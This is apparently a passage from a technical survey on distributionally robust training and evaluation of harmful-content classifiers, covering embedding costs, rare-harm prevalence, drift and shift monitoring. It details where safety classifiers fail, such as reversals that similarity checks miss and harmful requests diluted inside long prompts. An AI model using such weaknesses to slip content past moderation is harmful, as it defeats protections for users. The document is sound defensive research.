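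The second dataset must have labels, which a traffic log lacks. A team could have language models label the log, but the models' mistakes would add to the distance that the second radius has to cover. The panel that Ovalle and colleagues used disagreed with the human majority on 12% of requests. If all of those disagreements were errors, they could add as much as $0.12\kappa$ to that distance, before any allowance for sampling error or later drift.

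## What distance and radius mean for text when harm is rare

Every ambiguity set so far depends on the transport cost. In the two-point example, the prompts lay on a line and the cost was ordinary distance, but text has no built-in distance. The designer has to define one before the radius has any meaning.

### Measuring distance between texts

Counting the words that differ between two prompts is a poor measure of how far apart they are in meaning. It would put a translation as far from the original as an unrelated text, and "withhold the drug" close to "administer the drug". *SOL* (2026), a method for measuring gaps between collections of text, compares a language model's internal vectors instead, because token sequences have "no natural semantic ground metric". *OTROPE* (2026), a method for evaluating language models, also uses an embedding to define how far apart two prompt-response pairs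 are.

Doing the same is practical in moderation because many classifiers already run on embeddings. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), for example, classifies prompts from embeddings scaled to length 1. If the classifier is a logistic regression on the same vectors that define the transport cost, the weight-penalty formula applies directly. Two unit vectors with cosine similarity $s$ are $\sqrt{2-2s}$ apart, so distances range from 0 to 2.

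Real texts use only part of that range. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that the average embedding of 10,000 English sentences under one multilingual model has a length of about 0.85. Two random sentences are therefore typically only about 0.75 apart. Other models spread texts differently, so a radius chosen for one embedding model doesn't carry over to another.

### Pairs that test the cost

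When the maximiser moves an example to a different text, the example keeps its label unless the maximiser also changes it, which adds to the distance. Moving an example to a nearby text without changing its label therefore creates a mislabelled example if the two texts should have different labels. A good distance function must place rewordings and translations close enough to the original for a modest radius to cover them, and must place texts with opposite correct labels further apart than that. *Reflex-Guard* requires only a minimum distance between the average harmful embedding and the average benign one. This is a weaker condition, because individual harmful and benign texts can be very close even when the averages are far apart.

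One-word reversals are the hardest case. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a deployed check that uses cosine similarity to catch rewrites that change an instruction's meaning. It caught none of 56 such rewrites. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a similar example with a sentence about research grants. In the table, distances assume unit-length embeddings:

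| Change | Meaning | Cosine similarity | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Withhold the study drug" becomes "Administer the study drug" | Reversed | 0.961 | 0.28 |
| Grant sentence negated | Reversed | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| "May" becomes "may very well" in the grant sentence | Kept | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| Least similar faithful rewrite in Frias's audit | Kept | 0.869 | 0.51 |

Suppose the training set consisted only of the two drug sentences, which concern patients with chest tightness, with half the probability on each. By the calculation used for the two-point example, robust logistic regression scores both sentences 0.5 once the radius reaches a quarter of the distance between them, here 0.07. But the radius must be 0.51 to cover a shift in which every prompt changes as much as the one in the last row of the table. A large penalty $\kappa$ on changing labels doesn't help, because moving the "withhold"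 sentence a distance of 0.28 to the "administer" sentence puts a harmless label there without changing any labels.

Embeddings do capture reversals, but differences in wording have a larger effect. A reversal usually changes one word, while a faithful rewrite changes most of them. In all 180 of Frias's unmatched comparisons, the reversal moved the embedding less than the rewrite did. When Frias compared pairs with equal word overlap, the reversal moved the embedding further in 29 of 36 comparisons. The test is small, with 10 pairs per condition.

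*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, covering more than 275 languages, of whether embedding models place a translation closer to the original English sentence or to a version with one edit to its meaning. The models handled negation best and did worse on antonyms and on swaps of who did what to whom. On one of the datasets, accuracy fell by 16% when the edit was inside a paragraph instead of a single sentence. This drop is a concern for moderation because one harmful request may sit in a long, otherwise ordinary prompt.

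Translation causes the opposite error, because it can make texts with the same meaning look distant. *Steering beyond Language* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) used embeddings from the language model LLaMA-2-7B without training it to produce them. In 36.2% of comparisons, a sentence was closer to one with a different meaning in the same language than to its own translation. *CREST* (2025) found clusters of related languages among translations of a set of harmful prompts. Traffic may therefore move a long way by this measure when users of a new language join a service, even if they ask for the same things as everyone else. Embedding models trained on translations should do better.

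A quotation that condemns what it quotes resembles the one-word reversal. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) mentions a comment whose writer reports deleting an insult and repeats it word for word. Earlier researchers had identified such comments as a class of false positives in toxicity detection. Since embeddings follow wording closely, the report and the insult are presumably near each other. Engineers can test a candidate cost on pairs like these before relying on it. The training data for *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a multilingual safety classifier, is of a suitable kind because it pairs each harmful prompt with a benign one that shares its topic and much of its vocabulary but has a legitimate purpose.

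### Why the radius does not constrain rare harm

Even a perfect cost leaves a problem, because the radius limits average movement over all traffic. Let $p$ be the prevalence, and let $D_1$ and $D_0$ be the average distances that harmful and harmless items move. With label changes forbidden, the budget is

$$p\,D_1+(1-p)\,D_0\le\varepsilon,\qquad\text{so}\qquad D_1\le\varepsilon/p.$$

At a prevalence of 0.04%, the self-harm figure from OpenAI, a radius of 0.01 limits the average movement of harmful items to 25, but unit vectors are at most 2 apart. Moving every harmful item as far as possible uses at most $0.0004\times2=0.0008$, or 8% of the radius. The maximiser can therefore move harmful items anywhere, including on top of ordinary prompts. To limit their average movement to 0.2, the designer would have to cut the radius to 0.00008, which would give almost no protection against shifts in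 harmless traffic.

Suppose the harmful prompt at 2 in the two-point example has 0.04% of the probability, and prompts can move only between 0 and 2, just as unit length limits how far embeddings can move. At a radius of 0.01, the maximiser can move every harmful prompt to 0, where the classifier scores it 0.12. Recall at the usual threshold then falls to zero, but the average loss rises by only 0.0008.

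A bound on average loss is therefore only a weak bound on missed harm. An item that the classifier misses at a threshold of 0.5 has a loss of at least 0.693, so if training guarantees an average loss of at most $B$, the false negative rate is at most $B/(0.693\,p)$. At a prevalence $p$ of 0.04%, $B$ must be below 0.00028 to guarantee that the classifier catches any harm. A classifier that ignores its input and scores every prompt 0.0004 has an average loss of 0.0035, more than twelve times that limit.

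This problem remains when the input marginal is fixed. Even if the harmful share is also fixed at 0.04%, the maximiser can still change which logged inputs make up that share by exchanging harmful and harmless probability between them. Any such exchange adds at most 0.0016 to the transport cost.

### A separate ball for each class

The obvious repair is to give each class its own budget. Let $\hat P_0$ and $\hat P_1$ be the distributions of harmless and harmful training inputs. The ambiguity set becomes

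$$\mathcal P=\big\{(1-p)\,Q_0+p\,Q_1:\ W(Q_0,\hat P_0)\le\varepsilon_0,\ \ W(Q_1,\hat P_1)\le\varepsilon_1\big\}.$$

With $\varepsilon_1=0.2$, the maximiser in the last example can move only a tenth of the harmful prompts all the way to 0. The average loss on harmful prompts is then at most 0.327, compared with 2.127 for the single ball.

Giving each class its own ball does not necessarily change the trained classifier. For logistic regression with inputs free to move anywhere, the worst case is the average training loss plus $\big((1-p)\varepsilon_0+p\varepsilon_1\big)\lVert w\rVert_*$. A single ball whose radius equals the bracketed term gives the same objective. If the prevalence of harmful text, $p$, is 0.04%, a harmful-class radius $\varepsilon_1$ of 0.2 adds only 0.00008 to that term. To give the harmful class more influence, the designer also has to change how much each class counts,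 for instance by weighting the two worst-case losses equally or training against the larger one.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) combines both changes. It divides the training images into groups by label and by a misleading attribute, such as the background of a photograph. The maximiser can choose any mixture of the groups and can also move each example within its group, up to a distance inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size. Examples in a group of 100 can therefore move ten times as far as those in a group of 10,000.

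Jo and colleagues tested their method on a classifier that had to recognise blond hair. The rarest group was blond men, who wore no glasses in the training images and always wore them in the test images. The method reached 72.1% accuracy on the worst group, against 59.8% for GroupDRO, which varies only the mixture of groups. In a similar test on birds, it reached 93.7%, against 91.7% for GroupDRO. On the original versions of their three datasets, without such a shift, the gains over GroupDRO were about a percentage point or less. They tested only images and leave text to future work.

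The method needs enough labelled harmful examples to locate the centre of the harmful class's ball, and it needs a radius for each of the two classes. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains with Wasserstein Distributional Robustness under Limited Source Knowledge* (2022) uses several data sources to set the centres and radii. It centres each class's ball on a Wasserstein average of the sources and sets the radius to the distance from that centre to the furthest source. A moderation team could use different products or months as sources, which would tie the radius to shifts that have happened.

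The radii also have an upper limit. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets* (2021) assumes that the two balls do not overlap. If they overlap, the maximiser can give harmful and harmless items the same distribution of inputs, and no classifier can tell them apart. The balls stay separate if $\varepsilon_0+\varepsilon_1$ is less than the Wasserstein distance between the classes. The gap between the classes' average embeddings is easy to calculate and is a lower bound on that distance.

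Unlabelled traffic helps less with the harmful ball than with the harmless one, because the log does not show which few of its inputs are harmful. When support is restricted to logged inputs, the worst-case harmful distribution can put probability on any of them, including harmless ones.

### Training data with the wrong share of harm

Developers often balance their training sets to include enough harmful examples. If label changes are forbidden, every distribution in the ball has the same share of harm as the training set, as with OpenAI's selected samples. A ball of any radius around a balanced set therefore excludes traffic with 0.04% harm, so the guarantee never applies to that traffic.

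The usual remedy is to assign a finite distance $\kappa$ to changing a label, as recent work such as *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* (2026) still does. Reducing the prevalence of harm from 50% to 0.04% means relabelling 49.96% of the probability, so the radius must be at least $0.4996\kappa$. But the maximiser can instead use that radius to relabel 49.96% of the probability at every input. Each harmful training input is then harmful 50.04% of the time and each harmless one 49.96% of the time, so no classifier can have an average loss noticeably below that of a coin toss.

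Lowering $\kappa$ makes no difference, because it reduces the amount of budget needed for both uses in the same proportion. The smaller gap in OpenAI's data, from 40% to 3.4%, has the same effect to a lesser degree. At the radius that covers it, no classifier can guarantee an average loss below 0.657. The prevalence bounds that Frogner and colleagues add would exclude these particular distributions, but the radius would stay just as large.

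Reweighting closes the gap without using any of the radius. The engineer multiplies the weight of each harmful example in the balanced set by 0.0008 and of each harmless one by about 2, then centres the ball on the reweighted set. This requires an estimate of prevalence and assumes that harmful items still look as they did in training. If $\kappa$ is finite, the ball can also cover errors in the estimate. For example, if true prevalence is 0.1% instead of 0.04%, covering the difference uses only $0.0006\kappa$ of the radius.

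Even this small radius lets the maximiser relabel 0.06% of all traffic. Only 0.04% is harmful, so the maximiser could relabel every harmful item as harmless. Separate balls for the harmful and harmless classes avoid this problem and look like the better choice when harm is rare. They let the designer set prevalence as a parameter, or vary it over a range, without defining a distance between labels.

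Some researchers let the maximiser reweight examples as well as move them. *Gradient Flow Sampler-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) tests this on artificial points inside and outside a circle. It deletes the points near the circle's edge, which leaves the classes unbalanced. Moving and reweighting together gave a more robust decision boundary than moving alone. Reweighting individual texts instead of whole classes is much less promising. *OTROPE* was designed for cases where a text's probability under one distribution is almost zero relative to its probability under the other, so reweighting corrects almost nothing.

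### How many dimensions text really has

*Kernel Robust Hypothesis Testing* (2022) gives the same $N^{-1/d}$ rate for containment as Chen and Paschalidis. This rate is extremely slow for embeddings with hundreds or thousands of coordinates. The standard reply is that real text varies along far fewer directions than an embedding has coordinates.

Measurements suggest that text embeddings occupy far fewer dimensions locally than they have coordinates. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) embedded 10,000 Wikipedia texts and estimated this local dimension from the ratios of each text's distances to its two nearest neighbours. With classification prompts, the estimates were between 22 and 37 for embeddings with 768 to 4,096 coordinates. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that intrinsic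 dimension peaks at 19 to 22 inside six language models.

If the rate depends on this smaller number, containment becomes much easier but is still out of reach:

| Dimension | Data needed to halve the radius | Reduction in radius from 100 times the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | About $10^{308}$ times as much | 0.4% |
| 37 | 140 billion times | 12% |
| 22 | 4 million times | 19% |
| 8 | 256 times | 44% |

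When each class has its own ball, the radius of the harmful ball depends on the number of harmful examples. At a prevalence of 0.04%, labelling 100,000 random prompts yields about 40. Labelling 10 million would yield about 4,000, but in 22 dimensions this would shrink the radius by only a fifth.

The last row of the table has some basis in practice. Tsukagoshi and Sasano cut embeddings down to their first 8 coordinates, and two of their models lost very little classification accuracy. If a classifier uses only those 8 coordinates, the ball needs to contain only the distribution of those coordinates and the label. However, the accuracy figures average over five tasks, four of them on product and film reviews. Two texts like the drug sentences might have almost identical values in the 8 coordinates.

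Learning the radius from data doesn't avoid the problem either. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* proves that the guarantee holds at least as often as the learned radius is at least as large as the true distance, but the method still has to learn a radius that large.

### When the embedding itself moves

So far each text has had a fixed embedding. When a developer updates the embedding model, every text's embedding changes, even if users send the same texts as before. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated such drift for a toxicity classifier. They drew 10,000 comments, half of them toxic, from Civil Comments, a public collection of reader comments on news sites. They embedded the comments with two Qwen language models, scaled the embeddings to length 1 and trained a logistic regression on 7,000 of them. They then froze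 the classifier, perturbed the embeddings of 2,000 test comments and scaled them back to length 1.

The performance measure was ROC-AUC, the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one. It was between 0.85 and 0.90 before noise was added. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation $\sigma$ below 0.01 in each coordinate lowered it by less than 5%, but at $\sigma = 0.028$ the ROC-AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. Mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the errors had a confidence above 0.8. A team that monitored confidence alone could easily miss the failure.

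At $\sigma=0.02$, the drift that Sahoo and colleagues describe turns the whole embedding by about 31° and moves it by 0.53, because noise of this size in 896 coordinates has a total length of about 0.6. Their figure of about 1° is right for any single direction. By the ambiguity set's measure, the shift is large, about the same as the heaviest rewording in Frias's audit.

The maximiser could do similar damage with far less movement. Only the part of the random noise along the classifier's weight vector changes the score, and most of the noise lies in other directions. Moving each embedding about 0.02 along that vector would change scores by as much. A Wasserstein ball with a radius of 0.02 therefore includes changes as damaging as this noise, but not the noise itself.

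The collapse is also more abrupt than expected. For a linear classifier, the noise in the score grows in proportion to $\sigma$. If scores are roughly normal and noise of 0.01 reduces performance by less than 5%, then noise of 0.028 should leave the ROC-AUC near 0.7. Sahoo and colleagues report a similar collapse when they add one fixed vector to every embedding, which is odd because the vector shifts all scores by nearly the same amount and should hardly change their order. The result needs replication, preferably with real model updates, which Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge may behave differently. They did not test robust training.

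After an update to the embedding model, a team that has stored its labelled texts and its log can embed them again and retrain the classifier, as Sahoo and colleagues recommend. This removes the drift caused by the update, so the radius only has to cover changes in what people send.

### Costs that follow a learned representation

Plain distance treats every direction in the embedding space alike, which is why it handles the hard pairs so badly. Wang, Si and Liu (2026), in *Representation-Aware Distributionally Robust Optimization*, make movement more expensive along chosen directions. With a single direction $\theta$ of length 1 and a surcharge $\lambda_\theta\ge0$, their cost for classification is

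$$c(x,x')=\sqrt{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2+\lambda_\theta\big(\theta^\top(x-x')\big)^2}.$$

For logistic regression with label changes forbidden, this again leads to a weight penalty. Split the weights into a component $w_\theta$ along $\theta$ and a remainder $w_\perp$. The penalty is the radius times

$$\sqrt{\lVert w_\perp\rVert^2+\frac{w_\theta^2}{1+\lambda_\theta}}.$$

A large surcharge lets the classifier rely heavily on $\theta$ with little penalty. If the two drug sentences differed only along $\theta$, a surcharge of 99 would put them 2.8 apart instead of 0.28. The radius at which the classifier stops distinguishing them would rise from 0.07 to 0.7.

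Wang and colleagues tested the method on regression. In simulations with many candidate directions, its prediction error on future populations was 25.7% lower than that of standard Wasserstein training. Those populations had a shared component along the chosen directions, as the method assumes, plus random variation of equal size in every direction. They also predicted nine cell-surface proteins from gene activity, using 360 measurements from the target batches and directions learned from other batches. For more than half of the proteins, the share of variance explained rose by over 0.1. They chose the surcharges by cross-validation to reduce the influence of misleading directions, and in the main version of the method they set the radius by robust Wasserstein profile inference.

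For moderation, one could estimate $\theta$ from the difference between harmful prompts and benign twins like those in *HaloGuard 1.0*. Movement along directions that mark the language of a text should instead add little to the distance. Lin and colleagues find such directions by comparing translations of the same sentence with their average, and then remove them from the model's internal vectors. With one embedding method, this raised the score on a translation-matching test from 44 to 97. If a direction is removed from the embedding, movement along it adds nothing to the distance, so the classifier cannot use it.

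Another option is to improve the embedding. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) fine-tunes text encoders on examples written by a language model and reports much better handling of negation. Jo and colleagues measure distance in the last hidden layer of the classifier they are training. The scale of that layer has to be controlled, because multiplying its output by ten and dividing the final weights by ten leaves every prediction unchanged but makes distances ten times larger, so a fixed radius allows only a tenth as much movement. Scaling the vectors to length 1 prevents this.

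A learned cost can also overfit to the pairs that trained it. Frias tried to repair the similarity check with a rule that accounted for shared wording, but the rule's balanced accuracy fell from 0.750 on the original pairs to 0.533, close to chance, on pairs written separately. An extra transport cost along $\theta$ also assumes that harmful content will keep scoring high on $\theta$. If new harmful prompts score lower than the old ones, the extra cost puts them further from the training data, and the same radius covers fewer of them.

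## What tests on moderation systems show under ordinary shift

No published study appears to have trained a harmful-content classifier against a Wasserstein set restricted by production traffic. Chen and Paschalidis survey ways to constrain the maximiser with unlabelled data, citing Blanchet and Kang, and Frogner and colleagues, who all ran their experiments on general datasets. Someone may have tested the method on moderation under another name, but the evidence below is indirect because it comes from other ways of using traffic. These were tested under ordinary shift, meaning changes in traffic that are not a response to the classifier.

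### Aligning public data with production traffic

The most closely related study is by Markov and colleagues at OpenAI in 2022. They had plenty of labelled public text, but models trained on it did poorly on production traffic. The public examples were mostly short texts from places like Wikipedia and Twitter. Production inputs were usually much longer and often contained worked examples for the language model to imitate.

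Their network has an encoder $f$ that turns a text into an embedding, a classification head $h$ that scores the embedding for each category of harm, and a critic $g$ that gives the embedding a single number. Training solves

$$\min_{f,h}\Big\{L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,\max_{g}\Big|\,\mathbb E_{\text{labelled}}\,g(f(x))-\mathbb E_{\text{traffic}}\,g(f(x))\Big|\Big\}.$$

The critic learns to make its average output differ as much as possible between the two sources. If its output could change by at most 1 per unit of distance, the largest possible gap would equal the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of embeddings. Markov and colleagues limit this rate of change by clipping the critic's weights, so the gap is a rough, rescaled estimate of the distance. The encoder learns to shrink the gap while the classification head learns from the labels. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.01.

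In worst-case training, the distance limits how far the maximiser can move the data, usually in a fixed embedding. This method instead uses the distance as a penalty, which training reduces by changing the embedding. Its critic cannot move probability or change labels, there is no radius, and the method gives no bound on the loss in traffic.

The alignment penalty also doesn't depend on which items are harmful, so it would be just as small if harmful public text ended up beside harmless production text. If the two sets of embeddings matched perfectly, any classifier using them would flag the same share of each set. Suppose 40% of the labelled examples and 3.4% of traffic were harmful. The classifier's error rates on the two sets would then add up to at least 36.6%. This is a limiting case, because the match is only partial when $\lambda$ is small.

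Markov and colleagues tested alignment with three training sets. One had about 90,000 public examples, the next added 69,000 synthetic ones, and the last also added 60,000 labelled production items. The aligned models used 100,000 unlabelled production items as well. The table gives AUPRC on production data, with averages over all eight categories in the last row:

| Category | Public labels | Aligned | With synthetic examples | Aligned | With production labels | Aligned |
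|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | .063 | .281 | .086 | .296 | .621 | .632 |
| Hate | .417 | .491 | .551 | .476 | .843 | .818 |
| Threatening hate | .393 | .643 | .570 | .577 | .851 | .854 |
| Graphic violence | .165 | .453 | .093 | .507 | .443 | .533 |
| Harassment | .258 | .369 | .326 | .356 | .453 | .482 |
| Sexual content | .698 | .730 | .726 | .745 | .943 | .939 |
| All eight | .385 | .532 | .458 | .533 | .713 | .728 |

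With public labels alone, alignment improved every category and more than quadrupled the self-harm score to .281, which is still poor. Once the team had production labels, the average gain shrank to .015, and hate detection got worse. In the middle case, with synthetic examples, alignment undid more than half of the improvement those examples had brought to hate detection. Markov and colleagues suspect that the model could not find a representation that suited both sources.

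The figures for rare categories are probably noisy. The production validation set had about 5,500 items, and if those were a random sample of traffic, only about five would concern self-harm. Still, the gains for self-harm and graphic violence appear in all three comparisons.

Unlabelled traffic can help a lot when the labels come from somewhere else, but much less when the team has labelled the traffic itself. I expect restricted worst-case training to follow the same pattern because it uses the same information about inputs, though nobody has checked.

 

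The classifiers also date from 2022, and newer language models may start with a smaller gap between public text and traffic.

### Choosing which traffic to label

The same study measured what labelling achieves. Markov and colleagues picked production items for labelling in three ways at once: at random, from items that the current model scored above a threshold, and from items with scores nearest 0.5. This is called active learning, because the model helps to choose its own training examples. It changed what the labellers saw:

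| Category | Share of random samples | Share of selected samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% |
| Threatening hate | 0.03% | 0.67% |
| Any category | 3.4% | about 40% |

Self-harm's share of the random sample is about twice the 0.04% that the same paper gives for user prompts. A batch of 2,000 items to label would contain about two self-harm items if chosen at random and 37 if chosen this way. Finding 37 at random would take about 41,000 labels.

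To test the effect on the classifier, the team started from 6,000 labelled public examples and ran three rounds. In each round, the current model scored 500,000 production items, and reviewers labelled about 2,000 of them. Active learning improved every category more than random selection did, and the paper reports up to tenfold improvements for rare categories.

However, selection by score misses any kind of harmful item that the model confidently scores as harmless. Labellers see those items only through the random part of the sample, so a team that cut that part to save money would stop finding these errors, which are the ones it knows least about.

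Frogner and colleagues applied their ambiguity set to the same problem. A common rule is to label the item that would change the model most, measured by the size $f(x,y)$ of the gradient that the labelled item would add. Since the label is unknown, the rule averages over both labels using the model's own probabilities, which are unreliable exactly where the model is wrong. The robust version takes the lowest average impact over every distribution in the ambiguity set, and labels the item for which this is highest:

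$$\max_{x}\ \min_{Q\in\mathcal P}\ \mathbb E_Q\big[f(x,y)\mid x\big].$$

Tests of the robust rule covered 14 general datasets, starting from 20 labelled examples and stopping at 100. The robust rule did worse than random selection on five datasets, while the older rules of this type did worse on ten. It beat all the older rules on eight. Scores are 100 times the area under a curve of the model's likelihood. On the junk email dataset, the robust rule scored 69.9 and random selection scored 68.4. On Magic, a physics dataset, the robust rule scored 43.1 and random selection scored 52.2.

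The computing time is a serious obstacle. Each candidate took about 50,000 steps. At 0.022 seconds per step, the speed the researchers measured for training on one dataset, one processor would need about 17 years to rank 500,000 production items. A team would first have to draw up a shortlist using a faster method.

A large log also weakens the rule. One item among 100,000 has 0.001% of the probability, so unless the radius is almost at its minimum, the ambiguity set allows either label for that item. The robust score then equals the smaller of the two labels' impacts. Frogner and colleagues also tested scoring by the smaller impact alone, and it did worse than random selection on ten of the 14 datasets.

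### Unlabelled comments and toxicity detection

CivilComments offers a public test of whether unlabelled text helps a toxicity classifier. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, added 1.55 million unlabelled comments to a dataset of 448,000 labelled ones. The classifier has to work for comments that mention different demographic identities, and its score is its accuracy on the worst group:

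| Training | Worst-group accuracy | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled comments only | 66.6% | 1.6 |
| Plus the model's own labels for unlabelled comments | 66.9% | 2.6 |
| Plus prior training to fill in missing words in unlabelled comments | 65.7% | 2.3 |
| Plus true labels for the extra comments | 69.4% | 0.6 |

Neither way of using the unlabelled comments had an effect distinguishable from noise. Even training with the true labels for all the extra comments added only 2.8 points. Sagawa and colleagues note that ordinary training can neglect small groups even when labelled data are abundant, so the shortage of labels was only part of the problem.

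The 69.4% is a ceiling for methods that guess the missing labels and then minimise average loss. Worst-case training might exceed it because it changes the objective as well as the data. The benchmark is only a limited guide to production traffic, though, because the extra comments did not come specifically from the target groups, and the shift changes the proportions of familiar kinds of comment without adding new ones.

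Sagawa and colleagues ran two alignment methods on Amazon reviews, but none on CivilComments. Both methods used unlabelled text from the target reviewers, and both lowered accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile from 54.2% to 53.3%. OpenAI's large gains came under a much larger shift, from short public texts to long production prompts.

Later toxicity tests that use unlabelled data are hard to find. Sandoval and Topcu cite one related example, *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), in which detectors train on their own predictions as jailbreak prompts change.

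### Long prompts and conversations

Some ordinary shifts call for a different representation of the input. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using short prompts and some synthetic conversations. They then tested them on prompts made almost entirely of computer code, averaging over 900,000 tokens, with a harmful request placed somewhere inside:

| Classifier | Harmful long prompts missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Harmful conversations missed |
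|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detection prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% |

The linear probe fails because it averages over all 900,000 tokens, so a request of 100 tokens contributes only about 0.01% of the average and the surrounding code outweighs it. The attention probe can give some tokens more weight than others, but it still dilutes the signal. The probe the team selected for further work computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest.

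Training on long prompts worked slightly better than changing the design, but it took 22 times as much compute because the activations did not fit in the accelerators' memory. Taking a maximum risks flagging harmless text, since a longer prompt gives more chances for a high score. One variant flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

Restricted worst-case training would not have fixed the linear probe. A log would contain many long prompts, and the candidate set would include each one with both labels. But a long prompt with a harmful request has almost the same average activation as the code alone, so no linear classifier on those averages can separate the two, and training against the worst case would only make the probe less confident.

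Conversations in which the harmful purpose emerges over several turns remained difficult for every probe, even though the training data included some. A language model did better on them. Kramár and colleagues also combined the two, using Gemini 2.5 Flash for the roughly 8% of prompts on which the probe was uncertain. The combination had a lower weighted error than either classifier alone, although the error bars are wide.

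Validation on old data can be badly misleading. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) gives a smaller example, from a competition to classify the reasoning of AI systems as safe or unsafe. Training examples averaged 40 to 56 steps in a single language, while test examples averaged five steps and covered more than 15 languages. A fine-tuned language model's F1 score fell from 0.834 in validation to 0.448 in the test. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored lower in validation, at 0.793, but higher in the test, at 0.500. Choosing a Wasserstein radius by validation on old data carries the same risk.

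### Shift alarms and the collapse of reweighting

Leong monitored for shift without labels by comparing a classifier's most recent 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic (the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions). The tests covered four classifiers and five kinds of shift. In each of 800 runs, 500 harmless prompts were followed by 300 shifted ones, most of them harmful.

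Every run eventually set off an alarm. In 86.8% of runs, the alarm came after the shift began and a matching stream without a shift set off no alarm. With the shorter window, the average delay was about 40 prompts. Llama Guard 3 was slowest on prompts rewritten in Singlish, with a delay of 94 prompts, compared with 32 for the fine-tuned DeBERTa classifier.

These results provide little evidence about gradual changes in rare harm. The streams switched from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, and Leong stresses that the test measures a change in scores rather than a loss of accuracy. In a simulation with weaker shifts, the monitor detected 80% of cases only when at least 20% of traffic changed. A cumulative-sum test, which adds up small deviations over time, needed a 4% change and took about 930 prompts. If self-harm prompts rose tenfold from 0.04% of traffic, only 0.36% of traffic would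 change.

Harmless variety causes the opposite problem, false alarms. The 5.4-fold rise in false alarms, from 4.3% to 23.4%, came on a mixture of ordinary prompts, code, creative writing and conversations, and recalibration brought the rate down to 2.6%. Creative writing was the main cause. The classifier had scored 62% of the creative prompts as unsafe, and even after Leong removed those, the rest had an unusual distribution of scores. In one run on mixed traffic, the cumulative-sum test gave false alarms on nearly every stream, while in another it had a false-alarm rate of about 7%, so its advantage in the simulation may not carry over.

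Leong also tried using conformal prediction to repair the system after an alarm. This method outputs a set of possible labels, calibrated to contain the true one 90% of the time. If the set contains both labels or neither, the system abstains. To adjust for a shift, Leong gave more weight to calibration examples that resembled the new traffic, estimating the weights with a logistic regression trained to distinguish old embeddings from new ones.

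For three of the four classifiers, the regression separated old examples from new ones perfectly. Every calibration example then received the same minimum weight, so the reweighting had no effect, and the output contained no sign of the failure. On paraphrased prompts, the label sets for Llama Guard 3 contained the true label only 17.5% of the time before reweighting and 19% after.

Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions raised coverage on a collection of public jailbreak prompts from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. At 128 dimensions the weights collapsed again. Part of the problem is that there are more dimensions than examples. When Leong split one classifier's unshifted embeddings at random, the regression distinguished the two parts with 94% accuracy on the data used to fit it, but no better than chance on held-out data.

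The collapse is a reason to prefer a transport distance, which does not need old and new samples to overlap, but it is an imperfect test of reweighting. All of Leong's calibration examples were harmless and all of the shifted ones counted as harmful, so even exact weights could not have corrected for the change in labels.

### Correcting a deployed classifier

Sandoval and Topcu correct the classifier's decisions without changing the classifier itself. They train two small probes on its internal state, one for items it passed and one for items it blocked. Each probe estimates the probability that the decision conflicts with the operator's own policy, and the system reverses the decision if that probability exceeds one half.

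The probes were tested with three classifiers on two datasets. Agreement with the policy rose in all six combinations, and the probes caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the classifiers had missed. In the best case, agreement for a classifier called Beaver rose from 78.7% to 92.0%, but its false positive rate also rose, from 1.8% to 8.8%. A language model supplied the policy labels for both training and testing. Agreement with human labels improved in four of the six combinations.

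The researchers simulated drift by holding out ten categories of harm from the probes' training, then mixing one category at a time into Llama Guard 3's traffic, with its share rising steadily from zero to 30%. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 of these runs, when the new category made up a median of 11.5% of traffic. It also raised 14 false alarms in 90 runs without drift. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the scores also detected the drift in all 100 runs, slightly later but with no false alarms.

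After each alarm, the team labelled fresh items and retrained the probes, using a median of 600 labels. Performance was then within five percentage points of its earlier level in 79 of 100 episodes. The accepted update improved recall in only 44 of those 79 cases, and the median change was 1.4 points. Many of the labels were useful for confirming that the system still met its standard, but did not help repair it.

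More labels brought the total to 87 episodes. Retraining the probes could not fix some episodes. In one of these, fine-tuning the classifier itself raised its recall by 6.3 points, but a new probe was then needed to bring false positives back under control.

### What a unit of effort buys

Most of these results use different measures, so only rough comparisons are possible. The table assumes, for illustration, that one label takes 30 seconds:

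| Effort | New labels | Labelling time | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, before any production labels (Markov and colleagues) | 0 | 0 | Average AUPRC up .147, or .075 with synthetic examples |
| Labelling production traffic (Markov and colleagues) | 60,000 | 500 hours | Average AUPRC up .255 |
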